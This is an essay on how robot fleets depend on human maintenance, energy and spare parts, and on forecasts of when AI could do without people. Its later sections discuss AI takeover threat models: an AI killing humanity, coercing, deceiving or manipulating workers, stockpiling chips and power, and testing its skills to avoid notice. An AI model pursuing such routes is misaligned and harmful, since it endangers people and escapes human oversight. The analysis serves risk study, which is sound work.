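# The dependence of robot fleets on human maintenance, repair, energy supply and spare parts

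## What people do to keep robots running

A robot fleet is a group of robots or automated vehicles that have one operator and share support, parts and software, such as the welding arms in a car plant or the driverless taxis in a city. Fleets work for long stretches without a person at each machine, but they depend on six kinds of human work. Technicians do preventive maintenance, such as greasing joints or replacing cables on a schedule, and repair what fails. Other people supply energy, deliver spare parts and materials, clear jams and blockages that a robot cannot resolve itself, and maintain calibration and software.

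Robots' dependence on people matters in arguments about AI because a system that relies on people's work has a reason to keep them alive, and those people can stop it by refusing to work. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, calls AI self-sufficient once it has enough chips, power and robots to survive and multiply if every human died. Before that point, AI systems that killed everyone would not survive either.

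### A factory arm through the year

The Japanese manufacturer FANUC sells a family of six-jointed arms for welding and moving parts. Its maintenance schedule for them, which appears in Haas' *HRP 2 Mechanical Unit Operators Manual*, covers a robot that runs up to 3,840 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts on 240 days. Before each day's work, an operator cleans the arm and looks for damage. Where necessary, the operator also checks the joints for seeping oil, listens for unusual noise and confirms that the arm still reaches its programmed positions. The hand should drop no more than 5 millimeters when the motor power goes off, and a larger drop points to a brake fault. If the installation uses compressed air, somebody also has to refill a small lubricator, which runs dry in about 10 to 20 days.

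After three months a technician inspects the cables and connectors, retightens the bolts and removes dust and weld spatter. A thick enough layer of spatter lets welding current leak into the arm, where it can damage a motor. At the end of the year the technician repeats this work and replaces the four C-size batteries that preserve the record of each joint's position while the power is off. By FANUC's time allowances, the first year's scheduled tasks, excluding daily checks, take a little over seven hours, or about 0.2 percent of the hours the arm runs.

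In the third year, a technician does the heavier job of replacing the grease and oil in the robot's joints. For the three largest joints, the technician opens an outlet and pumps in new grease by hand, at one stroke every two seconds, until it pushes the old grease out. The technician then runs the arm for at least ten minutes with the openings uncovered to release the pressure. Pumping too hard can damage a seal and cause a leak. Maintenance also depends on suppliers, since FANUC specifies one brand of grease for these joints and refers customers to its local representative for replacement cables.

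Repair starts with finding the fault, which is often the hard part. FANUC's list of possible causes for vibration alone includes a loose floor bolt, a damaged gear, a failing motor, poor grounding and a partly broken wire that loses contact only in certain postures. Replacing parts also takes training. ABB's *IRB 6700 Mechanical Maintenance*, a five-day course in Shanghai on one of the company's large arms, teaches technicians to change motors, cables and gearboxes, and to recalibrate the robot after each change. Omron's *Robot Care*, a brochure for a service contract, lists maintenance skills by level, from the daily check up to disassembly and calibration. The most advanced jobs come up rarely, so a plant may have nobody on site who has done them recently.

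Calibration is easy to overlook because an arm that is working properly rarely needs it. In this procedure, which FANUC calls mastering, a technician moves a joint to a known position and records in the controller which sensor reading corresponds to it. Without that record, the arm cannot return accurately to the points in its program. *Maintenance and Troubleshooting for 6-Axis Robot Arms* (Futrell, 2024) describes the yearly battery change that protects the record. A reader who had inherited a laboratory of four FANUC robots after two years without maintenance reported in a comment below the article that all the batteries were dead and every robot needed mastering again.

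### A mobile robot through the year

A mobile warehouse robot has fewer heavy joints than an arm but more contact with dirt, floors and people. Mobile Industrial Robots' *Periodic maintenance tasks for operators* gives a schedule for a robot that lifts loads on forks, starting with a weekly check of the laser scanners for cracks and scratches. A damaged scanner can make the robot stop without cause or steer around obstacles that do not exist. The schedule also includes pressing each emergency stop button every three months to confirm that it works and, twice a year, testing the braking distance and feeling the wheel bearings for wear.

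At the end of the year, a technician replaces all the drive and caster wheels, whatever their condition. This is as much for navigation as for traction. The robot estimates its position partly from the turning of its wheels, so worn or skidding wheels make the estimate less accurate, and the robot starts to fail on routes it used to complete. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250* (2021) gives a service interval of six months for a smaller model without forks.

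These robots charge themselves by docking at a station and drawing current through metal pads, but a person has to clean the pads with sandpaper every month because dirt makes the connection unreliable. Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, has an arrangement with a towing company to haul away cars that lose power in traffic, according to The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open*.

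People also decide what the robot does and where. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2020) covers creating the markers and positions the robot drives to, composing its missions, setting up hazard zones, updating the software and making backups. People do much of this work at installation, but they repeat some of it whenever a warehouse moves its shelves.

The remaining work, handling exceptions, cannot be scheduled. An exception is a situation the robot cannot resolve itself, and an intervention is a human act, on site or remote, that resolves it. For example, a Waymo car cannot set off while a passenger door is ajar. Euronews' *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (2026) reports that in a pilot program in Atlanta, the delivery company DoorDash alerts a nearby driver, who comes and shuts the door. One driver reported being offered $6.25 for the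 job, plus $5 on proof of completion. Waymo expects later vehicles to have automated doors, which would remove this exception but not others.

In warehouses, the typical problem that needs a person is an object on the floor. At one Amazon fulfillment center in California, 25 to 30 people on a shift wear vests that make the robots slow down or route around them. When an item falls out of a storage pod, for example, Gregory Moss, one of these workers, activates his vest, walks out among the robots and retrieves it. Amazon also lists robotic floor monitors, flow control specialists and reliability maintenance engineers among the new jobs its technology has created. These jobs, which the company presents as evidence of new careers, give a fair idea of the ongoing work that a large fleet leaves to people.

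### How engineers count stops

Robot makers most readily quote the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the total operating hours of a set of maintained machines divided by the number of failures. If ten robots run for 1,000 hours each and fail five times in total, the MTBF is 2,000 hours.

What counts as a failure makes a great difference. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, sets out the definitions of SEMI E10, a standard for chip-making machines. An unplanned stop counts as an assist if an operator or a host computer can restart the machine without replacing any part other than specified consumables. Any other unplanned stop is a failure. Both kinds are interrupts, and their rates add:

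1/MTBI = 1/MTBF + 1/MTBA

Here MTBI is the mean time between interrupts and MTBA is the mean time between assists. The metal-coating machine that Weidman worked on had a specified MTBF of 250 hours. If such a machine also needed an assist every 50 hours, it would be interrupted about every 42 hours, and the MTBF would not count five out of six of those interrupts. The MTBF also excludes planned maintenance, which took up about 7 percent of that machine's time.

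MTBF is therefore a poor guide to unattended run time, which is how long a system keeps doing its job after the last human action. If a warehouse robot works for nine hours after its last human contact and then stalls against a fallen box, its unattended run time is nine hours, whatever its MTBF. MTBF is also not a machine's lifespan, though IEEE's *Mean Time Between Failures (MTBF)* describes reading it that way as a common mistake. If 1,000 new robots run for 1,000 hours each with ten failures in total, their MTBF is 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years, even though none of them has run for six weeks.

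### Why the shortest unmet need sets the limit

The six kinds of work are needed at different intervals because they arise from different physical processes. A mobile robot drains its battery in hours, in proportion to the work it does. Jams happen by chance, perhaps after hours or days, and more often where the robot handles more objects. Grease and gears age mainly with running time. FANUC sets the grease change at three years or 11,520 hours, and ABB's *IRB 6700* (2014) calls for a gear inspection or overhaul after eight years of three-shift work. The small batteries that protect an arm's position record run down even when the arm is idle, so FANUC specifies changing them every year. Designers can lengthen some of these intervals. Denso Robotics' *Interval and Purposes*, for example, lists a two-year interval for the same kind of battery.

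If everybody stopped work at the same moment, the machine would halt when the first of these clocks ran out. With t₁, t₂ and so on for the times at which each unmet need would stop the machine, the unattended run time is the smallest of them:

T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Suppose a mobile robot has ten hours of charge, is due to jam in three days, and has wheels that will last a year and a gearbox that will last eight. Without human help, it will stop after ten hours if its charging station is dead, or after three days, when it jams, if the station works. Doubling the gearbox's life would not keep it running longer in either case, so the durability of a robot's strongest parts is a poor guide to how long it could run without people.

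Reliability engineers use the same logic in the series model, where the first component to fail brings down the whole system. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, presents it as a model for systems that nobody repairs, which include factory robots once their technicians leave.

The handbook also covers redundant systems, which keep working as long as a minimum number of their units do. A warehouse with 100 robots that needs only 80 can operate until the twenty-first fails, so a fleet may keep running long after the first breakdown. The calculation assumes that robots fail independently, but those in a fleet share a power supply, a software system and often a single main aisle. Losing any of these can stop all 100 at once.

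A missed service date seldom stops a robot that day. Makers build in a margin, and an arm with overdue grease will usually keep working while its gears wear faster. Some neglect does no visible harm until something else goes wrong. For example, a dead position battery makes no difference to an arm while the controller has power. But after a power cut the arm may have lost its position record, and restoring the power will not be enough to get it working again.

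### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of robots and human labor often mix up three questions: how long machines run if nobody touches them, whether robots could do the support work, and whether the whole industry behind the robots could run without people. In a design study for an automated factory on the Moon, Freitas and Zachary (1981) made a distinction that helps to separate these questions. They distinguished between production, in which a machine turns inputs into useful output, repair, in which it restores itself, and replication, in which it makes a complete copy of itself. They expected that an automated factory that could only produce would sooner or later fall into disrepair or become obsolete, and human construction workers would then have to overhaul or replace it.

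Unattended run time answers only the first question. In principle anyone can measure it by leaving the robots alone until they stop, but a long run may show only that the last technician did a thorough job. A short run does not settle the second question either, because it would hardly matter that each machine needed daily attention if other robots could clear every jam and change every wheel.

Labels such as "unmanned" tend to obscure the work people still do in automated plants. Freitas and Zachary reported FANUC's plan for a plant in which robots would make other robots virtually without human intervention. The plan included 100 supervisory staff in the first year and about 200 after five years. That was less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory with the same output, but the plant would still have stopped without them.

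Even a robot that could replace its neighbor's wheels would need a supply of new ones, so the third question is closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. A workshop that could make 96 percent of what its machines are made of, but had to buy the microchips and bearings, would have a parts closure of 96 percent. *Are self-replicating machines feasible*, a paper from a 2015 space conference, counts a factory as fully closed only if it also makes all the tools for making its components.

 

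*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) divides closure into matter, energy and information (the ability to direct all the work). Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96 percent closure was attainable for particular products. Engineers call the parts that must still come from outside "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that humans cannot make. For a lunar base, 96 percent closure would be a great success, because it would cut the material that rockets must deliver by a factor of 25. But an industry that has lost its suppliers is limited by the missing 4 percent as soon as its stocks run out. Microchips are the standard example of a vitamin part, because producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

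Full closure is possible at least in the sense that a set of machines can supply all the parts for its own renewal. Freitas and Merkle cite the argument that all the factories in the United States, taken together, can evidently produce more factories, since they produced the existing ones. They also point to Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which a century ago made nearly all the parts of its cars from raw materials supplied by Ford's own mines, forests and plantations. People worked at every stage in both examples, so neither shows whether machines could also do those people's work.

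## The case that robots will need people for decades

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee differed by about forty years over when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it would more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, put the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen. He found it hard to put a number on the question, so his reasons matter more than the exact percentages.

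Lee expects the delay to come from what a robot fleet needs besides software, such as factories, capital, permits and affordable repair. By Cotra's account, he had already written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so fast progress in software does little by itself to refute him.

### Why working robots spread slowly

Six years before the debate, Lee went to George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship Technologies' delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work very well, and Lee wrote an article suggesting that they would soon be everywhere. By 2026 the company was far bigger, but its robots had not spread as widely as Lee had suggested.

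Lee could not say exactly why, but he suspected that the robots had to become more reliable and easier to repair, that maintaining them took some human labor, and that delivering lunch left too little profit to pay for fast growth. As far as he could tell, the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

Starship is good evidence that a working robot can still spread slowly, but weaker evidence about AI's supply chain, where the profits could be much larger. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that the financial case for automating a chip factory was far stronger. Lee asked whether relying on people really limited such factories. He said that replacing the workers would save thousands of salaries, but doubted that the machines would run much faster. He agreed that building more chip factories would be profitable, but suspected that unwritten expertise was scarcer than workers. He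 added that he did not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

Lee's other example, Waymo, shows how hard it is to predict when the last rare failures will go away. He recalled that ten years earlier, the company's software was handling 99 percent of cases correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99 percent, which meant going from one failure in 100 cases to one in 10,000. Waymo's driverless cars now work, but Lee still expects the company to need years to replace most taxis, because building factories and winning regulators' approval take time.

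### Why cheap repair matters as much as skill

Lee thinks that replacing people altogether will take humanoid robots, which have arms, legs and hands and can move around in places built for people. Companies already make them, though he considers their hands far inferior to human ones. Even a skillful humanoid would be of little use if it cost a million dollars, ran for an hour or two on a battery and needed repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

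Reliability matters more as the fleet grows. Suppose 100 million humanoids work around the clock, each breaks down once a week, and each repair takes eight hours and one new motor. If other robots could do the repairs, the labor would occupy only about 5 percent of the fleet. The bigger problem would be supplying 5.2 billion motors a year. If each robot broke down once in ten years, 10 million motors a year would be enough. Lee acknowledged that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could constantly repair or replace robots that failed every week, but he thinks it would need vastly more bodies.

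Once a working prototype exists, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Even if production doubled every year from 10,000 humanoids in the first year, roughly the figure Cotra used for current output, companies would need about 14 years to build 100 million and about 17 to build a billion. Lee agreed that growth of this kind is fairly predictable once it has started. Most of his 50 years must therefore pass before there is a robot worth making in such numbers.

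### The last few percent of each job

Lee argued that companies have no reason to buy a humanoid for most tasks, because a simpler machine that is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair can do 90 percent of the work if somebody sets a box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job this way, hire a person for the rest, and then expand production with both. The rest would include work in mines, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces, so the workers would have to be as spread out as the tasks.

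The costs partly support his argument. If a job costs $100 in wages and a machine does 99 percent of it, a second machine that did the rest could save at most $1. That saving would rarely cover the cost of a general-purpose robot.

But the saving from automating the last 1 percent of the work stays small only while workers are easy to find. If one person looks after each 100 robots and the company cannot fill a vacancy, all 100 may stand idle. A machine that could do the missing person's work would then be worth the robots' combined output. Lee's forecast is therefore most plausible if robot numbers grow slowly enough for hiring to keep up. If they grew very fast, the last 1 percent could become the most profitable part of the job to automate.

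The chance Lee gives to "never" rests on the more speculative idea that the human body may have advantages that steel and plastic cannot match. A cut finger heals, for example, and engineers do not know how to manufacture anything similar. Lee compared this to flight, where airplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. Still, he thought enough smart AI systems would probably find some solution, though it might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

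### Why killing the maintainers could be suicide

Lee's forecast is mostly about what companies will find worth building. In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, starts from robots' present dependence on people and asks what it would mean for an AI that might want to kill everyone. TAI stands for transformative artificial intelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts responds that both sides can lose a conflict.

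The argument goes as follows:

1. AI systems run on electricity from a grid whose power plants need human operators. The plants' many parts break, and people make the replacements.
2. The chips also wear out. AI Impacts gives them a life of about 5 to 7 years. Their replacements come from an extremely complicated supply chain, with only a few key companies at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads.
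3. An AI that killed these people would destroy the system that keeps it running.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to survive in order to pursue them.
5. It could not be confident of rebuilding the supply chain by itself unless it had first tested that it could do every part of the work.
6. Killing everyone without such a test would therefore be a gamble with its own existence, and a poor route to lasting power.

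The first two steps are not equally important at first. An AI can run only until its most urgent unmet need stops it, so a chip's life of several years matters only once the AI has secured its electricity.

One of the four objections AI Impacts considers is that a very capable AI could work out the missing skills for itself. AI Impacts accepts that it might, but thinks relying on skills the AI had never tried would be an unacceptable risk. Good robot hands would not be enough, because most people have good hands and still find these trades hard to learn.

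The AI could also test its skills first. AI Impacts replies that people would then be much more likely to notice, because it is hard to tell whether an AI is lying about its goals but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or running its own grid. This answer seems to me the weakest of the four, because people can notice something without objecting to it. If a chip company paid an AI to run its factory, the AI could test its skills openly and the company would welcome its success.

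Third, the AI could enslave or persuade the workers it needs until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group, since the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant specialists around the world. The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts concedes that its argument would not apply to an AI without long-term goals. Such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources and kill people, though it could still commit something like murder-suicide, as some humans do.

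A commenter on the AI Impacts post argues that it overstates the difficulties because it never considers them from the AI's side, as problems to solve. The commenter agrees that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, and wonders how many. As a start, the commenter asks what someone with the influence of a chief financial officer at a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without people. The comment lists no measures, but buying solar panels and storing spare chips would be obvious ones. These would give an AI more time to learn how to become self-sufficient, but would not be enough on their own.

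Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other difficulties in reply to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. One argued that any AI able to kill everybody in an instant would already have made itself independent of people. This objection is weaker than it appears, because it accepts that independence has to come first. Another reader thought that an AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or have enough automated industry to give it years to learn repair. A third imagined a less competent AI that did enormous damage without thinking ahead, and discovered only when it needed maintenance that nobody was left to provide it. Dependence on people would not deter such a system, because it would not understand the dependence in time.

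*One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans*, another LessWrong post, focuses more on how long replacing people would take. An AI would have to take over every stage of production, from silicon mining and metal casting to final assembly, and the logistics would be slow. The post suggests that other AI systems with an interest in protecting people would probably appear in the meantime, but it gives little reason to expect this beyond the claim that such systems are at least as likely as hostile ones.

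A 2025 study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND, an American research organization, reaches a related conclusion without assuming that an AI values its own survival. According to Vermeer's article in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. It would need the last because some people would survive the initial collapse, and it would have to keep working to reach them. Even a suicidal AI would therefore have to outlast its maintainers for a while. An AI could still do terrible harm without this ability, which is required only for complete extinction.

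### From today's machines to a forecast

Neither AI Impacts nor RAND gives a reason to think the dependence will last for decades. AI Impacts describes today's power plants and chip suppliers, and AI systems that cannot yet replace either. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) similarly quotes RAND on the infrastructure on which AI "currently depends". Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Both arguments could be right today and stop applying once robots can run the supply chain.

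Lee's claim that robots will need people for decades depends on good humanoids being a long way off, repair staying expensive, and companies continuing to hire people for the last few percent of the work. His evidence is mainly the history of sidewalk robots and driverless cars, along with what he calls a strong intuition that things in the physical world take longer than people expect. This is a reasonable basis for doubting a short forecast, but it offers little help in choosing between 20 years and 50.

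Few detailed engineering estimates exist. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody has worked out how long AI systems of a given ability would need to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labor could double it in a matter of weeks. If he is right, expanding the energy supply need not take decades. But he assumes the abundant robot labor that Lee doubts will arrive soon.

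To see whether he should change his mind, Lee plans to watch the number of humanoids, what they cost and how easily their owners can repair them. The robots' hands would not have to be perfect, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If humanoids made up a growing share of the workforce, he could imagine full automation after a decade or so. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built very few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra agreed with much of this, but she would also count specialized machines if they were taking over more of the work of producing chips and power.

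## The case that the need for people could end within about ten years

Cotra accepts that today's AI systems clearly cannot do without people. In the January 2026 essay that set out her idea of self-sufficient AI, she wrote that it would take a very broad range of extreme abilities. She still thought it might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. On this view, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and keep growing for centuries.

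The forecast rests on the expectations that AI will learn to do almost every kind of physical work and that companies will use it for that work almost as soon as it can.

### What AI would have to do for itself

Cotra's definition requires AI systems to survive and multiply without people, so their most urgent task would be to avoid powering down. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the data centers, repairing equipment and eventually replacing it. To multiply, the AIs could at first fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient, which takes no physical work. Once those gains ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants.

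To keep growing after that, the AIs would need new sources of energy and raw materials as the old ones ran short, which would require new science. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, or protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

AI systems that could run the power plants but not make chips would fail Cotra's test, even if they outlived humanity by several years. So would AI systems that had all the necessary skills but that companies had not yet put to work. If people were still running the power plants when humanity died out, even a very capable AI might not be able to build and deploy enough robots in time to save the grid. Cotra considers it an advantage that her definition depends on deployment as well as skill, because this brings out disagreements about how quickly companies will automate. She expects a period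 in which people still do a few jobs and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

### Why robots might learn the way language models did

Programmers first automated mental work one task at a time, with separate programs for arithmetic and chess. Then companies trained language models on a very broad range of material, and the models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. In her debate with Lee in *Asterisk*, Cotra said she thinks physical work will follow the same pattern. Factory machines do one job each, and self-driving cars handle a wide range of situations but can only drive. She expects general-purpose robots to come next. They would learn by imitating people and by trial and error, and could take on tasks nobody trained them for.

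This is also her answer to a problem that Collier, the moderator, raised. Chip production depends on thousands of parts and materials from other industries, and for many of them there is little reason to develop a special robot. If one kind of robot could learn most jobs, nobody would have to automate each one separately.

The comparison with language models holds only if robots mainly lack skill, because better training will not be enough if they mainly lack good bodies. Cotra leans toward skill as the bigger obstacle, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. The best evidence for her view is that people can evidently do a great deal with crude mechanical hands. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remotely controlled machines to build underwater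 structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

These examples are much weaker evidence of durability. A remote manipulator shows that a machine can do a delicate job while technicians maintain it, but not that it can work for years at a reasonable cost. A more capable controller would not help Lee's robot with the worn-out elbow motor unless other robots could replace the motor cheaply.

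Cotra gave two replies to Lee's point about the unwritten expertise of chip workers. The first is that companies will have good reason to train AI on this expertise while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. The second is that AI may become good enough at learning to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This second reply is more convincing for a factory that is already running, where mistakes cost money, than for AI systems that have just lost their human suppliers and have only a limited stock of spare parts to practice on.

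Familiar kinds of robots might turn out to be unnecessary. Cotra thinks AI far more intelligent than people could direct humans and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Such machines could bypass most of the supply chain for motors and bearings. She finds it hard to assign this a very low probability, but this mainly reflects her uncertainty, and she did not offer a design or timetable. Lee disagreed with her about how fast even very intelligent systems could discover radically new technology.

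### Why companies would be in a hurry

Cotra expects AI companies' demand for chips to grow faster than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can expand production. She argues that automation would be valuable mainly because it would let companies build more chip factories, even if each factory ran only a little faster. Collier adds that a shortage of trained workers keeps hindering efforts to bring chip production to the United States.

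Binder gives a simple calculation of how strong the incentive to buy robots could be. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labor at $30 an hour around the clock, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This leaves out repairs, electricity and time when the robot is stuck. But even a robot that cost twice as much and worked half the time would pay for itself in less than six months. If robots could do the work, ordinary breakdowns would not remove the reason to buy them.

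### The industrial explosion

Other researchers have tried to calculate how fast an economy could grow once robots can build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories start building more robot factories. In the last stage, very small machines do the building. Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to begin after AI has automated mental work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

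For the initial speed, they compare the value of a factory's equipment with the value of what it produces in a year:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

In 2022 the value added by American manufacturing was about half the value of its physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night with better management could cut this to a year or less.

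They also estimate that a humanoid that cost $100,000 and did work worth $240,000 a year would pay for its own construction in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories in weeks, when a factory now takes one or two years. They again arrive at about a year after allowing for this and for cheaper AI labor, although at one point in their appendix they settle on "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

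Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as experience makes robots cheaper to build, until the number of robots doubles in days or weeks. They base that doubling time on a comparison with animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison shows that fast replication is physically possible, but not that anyone could design machines that do it. They call their work a rough research note.

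Binder's estimate rests on much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used a method devised by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if machines did the work. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. He assumes no new technology. Growth is slower today because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. They do so partly because there would be nobody to staff more factories. With robot workers, most of the output could go into building more machines.

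The beginning would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder's model suggests that if AI that could do human work at a competitive price arrived today, total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

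These calculations support only part of Cotra's forecast, since both start from the point when AI can already do the work. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to being able to do it, and that nobody knew whether they would get there in 2030 or 2050. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

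Production could also grow fast while still depending on people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. He thinks engineers would probably have automated those tasks by then. But 20-fold growth takes more than four doublings, and until those tasks were automated, the economy would stop if the people disappeared. An industrial explosion could therefore be under way for years before AI met Cotra's definition.

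The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are extremely optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they consider annual economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 or 5 percent is more reasonable, because new abilities affect the economy only after long delays. If they are right, Binder's yearly doublings will not have spread through the economy by 2036. Cotra could still be right, since the chip and power industries might automate while the rest of the economy changed slowly. But those industries' supply chains would have to be fairly easy to separate from everything else, which Collier doubted.

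### How long it would take to convert the factories and mines

Because Cotra's definition depends on deployment, her date depends on two unknowns: when AI and robots become able to do all the work, and how long companies then take to install them. To meet the ten-year date, the abilities must exist by early 2034 if installation takes two years, or by early 2031 if it takes five.

Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She argues that the industry is not heavily regulated and is open to new technology. AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and they could take over suppliers that moved too slowly. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated most of the work by the time AI gains the last abilities it needs, so companies would only have to upgrade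 systems they already used.

Cotra's last point is her strongest, because it means that much of the conversion could happen before the delay she estimates begins. Her other points apply better to AI laboratories and chip designers than to mines and power plants. An AI company that buys a mine still has to get permits, order equipment and wait for delivery. In Binder's model, the first large expansion of robots and machine tools also takes several years, even with capable AI available from the start. Self-sufficiency might need fewer robots than Binder's booming economy, which would have tens of millions within a few years. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. But she did not work out how long it would take to build and install that many, so her figure for the delay is a judgment about how companies behave.

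### What faster AI research does and does not show

AI's ability to do mental work, one part of Cotra's forecast, has improved faster than she expected. In her predictions for 2026, which Planned Obsolescence published on January 14, she thought that by the end of the year AI probably still wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top mathematics journal. By August, according to Binder, AI systems had begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems.

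Her forecasts for software also proved too cautious. She had expected that by December the best AI would succeed about half the time at programming tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A model estimated to manage 12-hour tasks was already available in February, and she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

In April, Cotra set out in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) how progress in research could lead to physical self-sufficiency. She expected AI to be able to continue AI research without people, at least slowly, within a couple of years. After roughly another two, losing the AIs would slow research more than losing all the humans. A year later, human researchers would only hinder the work. These three steps would take about five of her ten years. The resulting systems would learn new skills from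 far less data, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. According to the full Planned Obsolescence post, the remaining work would mainly be to deploy AI in enough places and manufacture enough machines for it to control.

The first steps may now take much less time. METR, the research organization where Cotra works, reported in November on how much AI was speeding up work at the AI company Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from this report that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In response to the same findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably surpass human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They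 define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Cotra had expected AI to take about four years from April to reach a similar point.

If robots are held back by a lack of skill, this is a good reason to expect useful robots sooner. Language models can already run robot arms and fly drones, and similar training methods have taught robots to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But METR measured research and programming, not physical repairs such as replacing a gearbox. Faster research does not show that robots can do such work reliably, and they would still have to be installed in mines and power plants.

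Forecasters who follow the same progress disagree widely about physical automation. In Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by then, but his median date for full automation was 2040.

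Cotra said she would lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robotics stalled or if automation failed to spread through the chip and power industries. She suggested mapping which jobs are done by people and which by robots at TSMC and in power production, and tracking how the division changes.

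## The case that needing some people restrains AI very little

Cotra and Lee disagree about when robots could replace everybody, but an AI that wanted power might not have to wait until then. Enough people might keep repairing power lines and changing gearboxes for it because they were paid, afraid, sympathetic or deceived.

Cotra writes in her January essay in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to survive killing everyone, but could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. The systems could also manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure they lacked, perhaps in secret, as an AI does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. She therefore thinks it would be a mistake to put off safeguards until AI is obviously self-sufficient.

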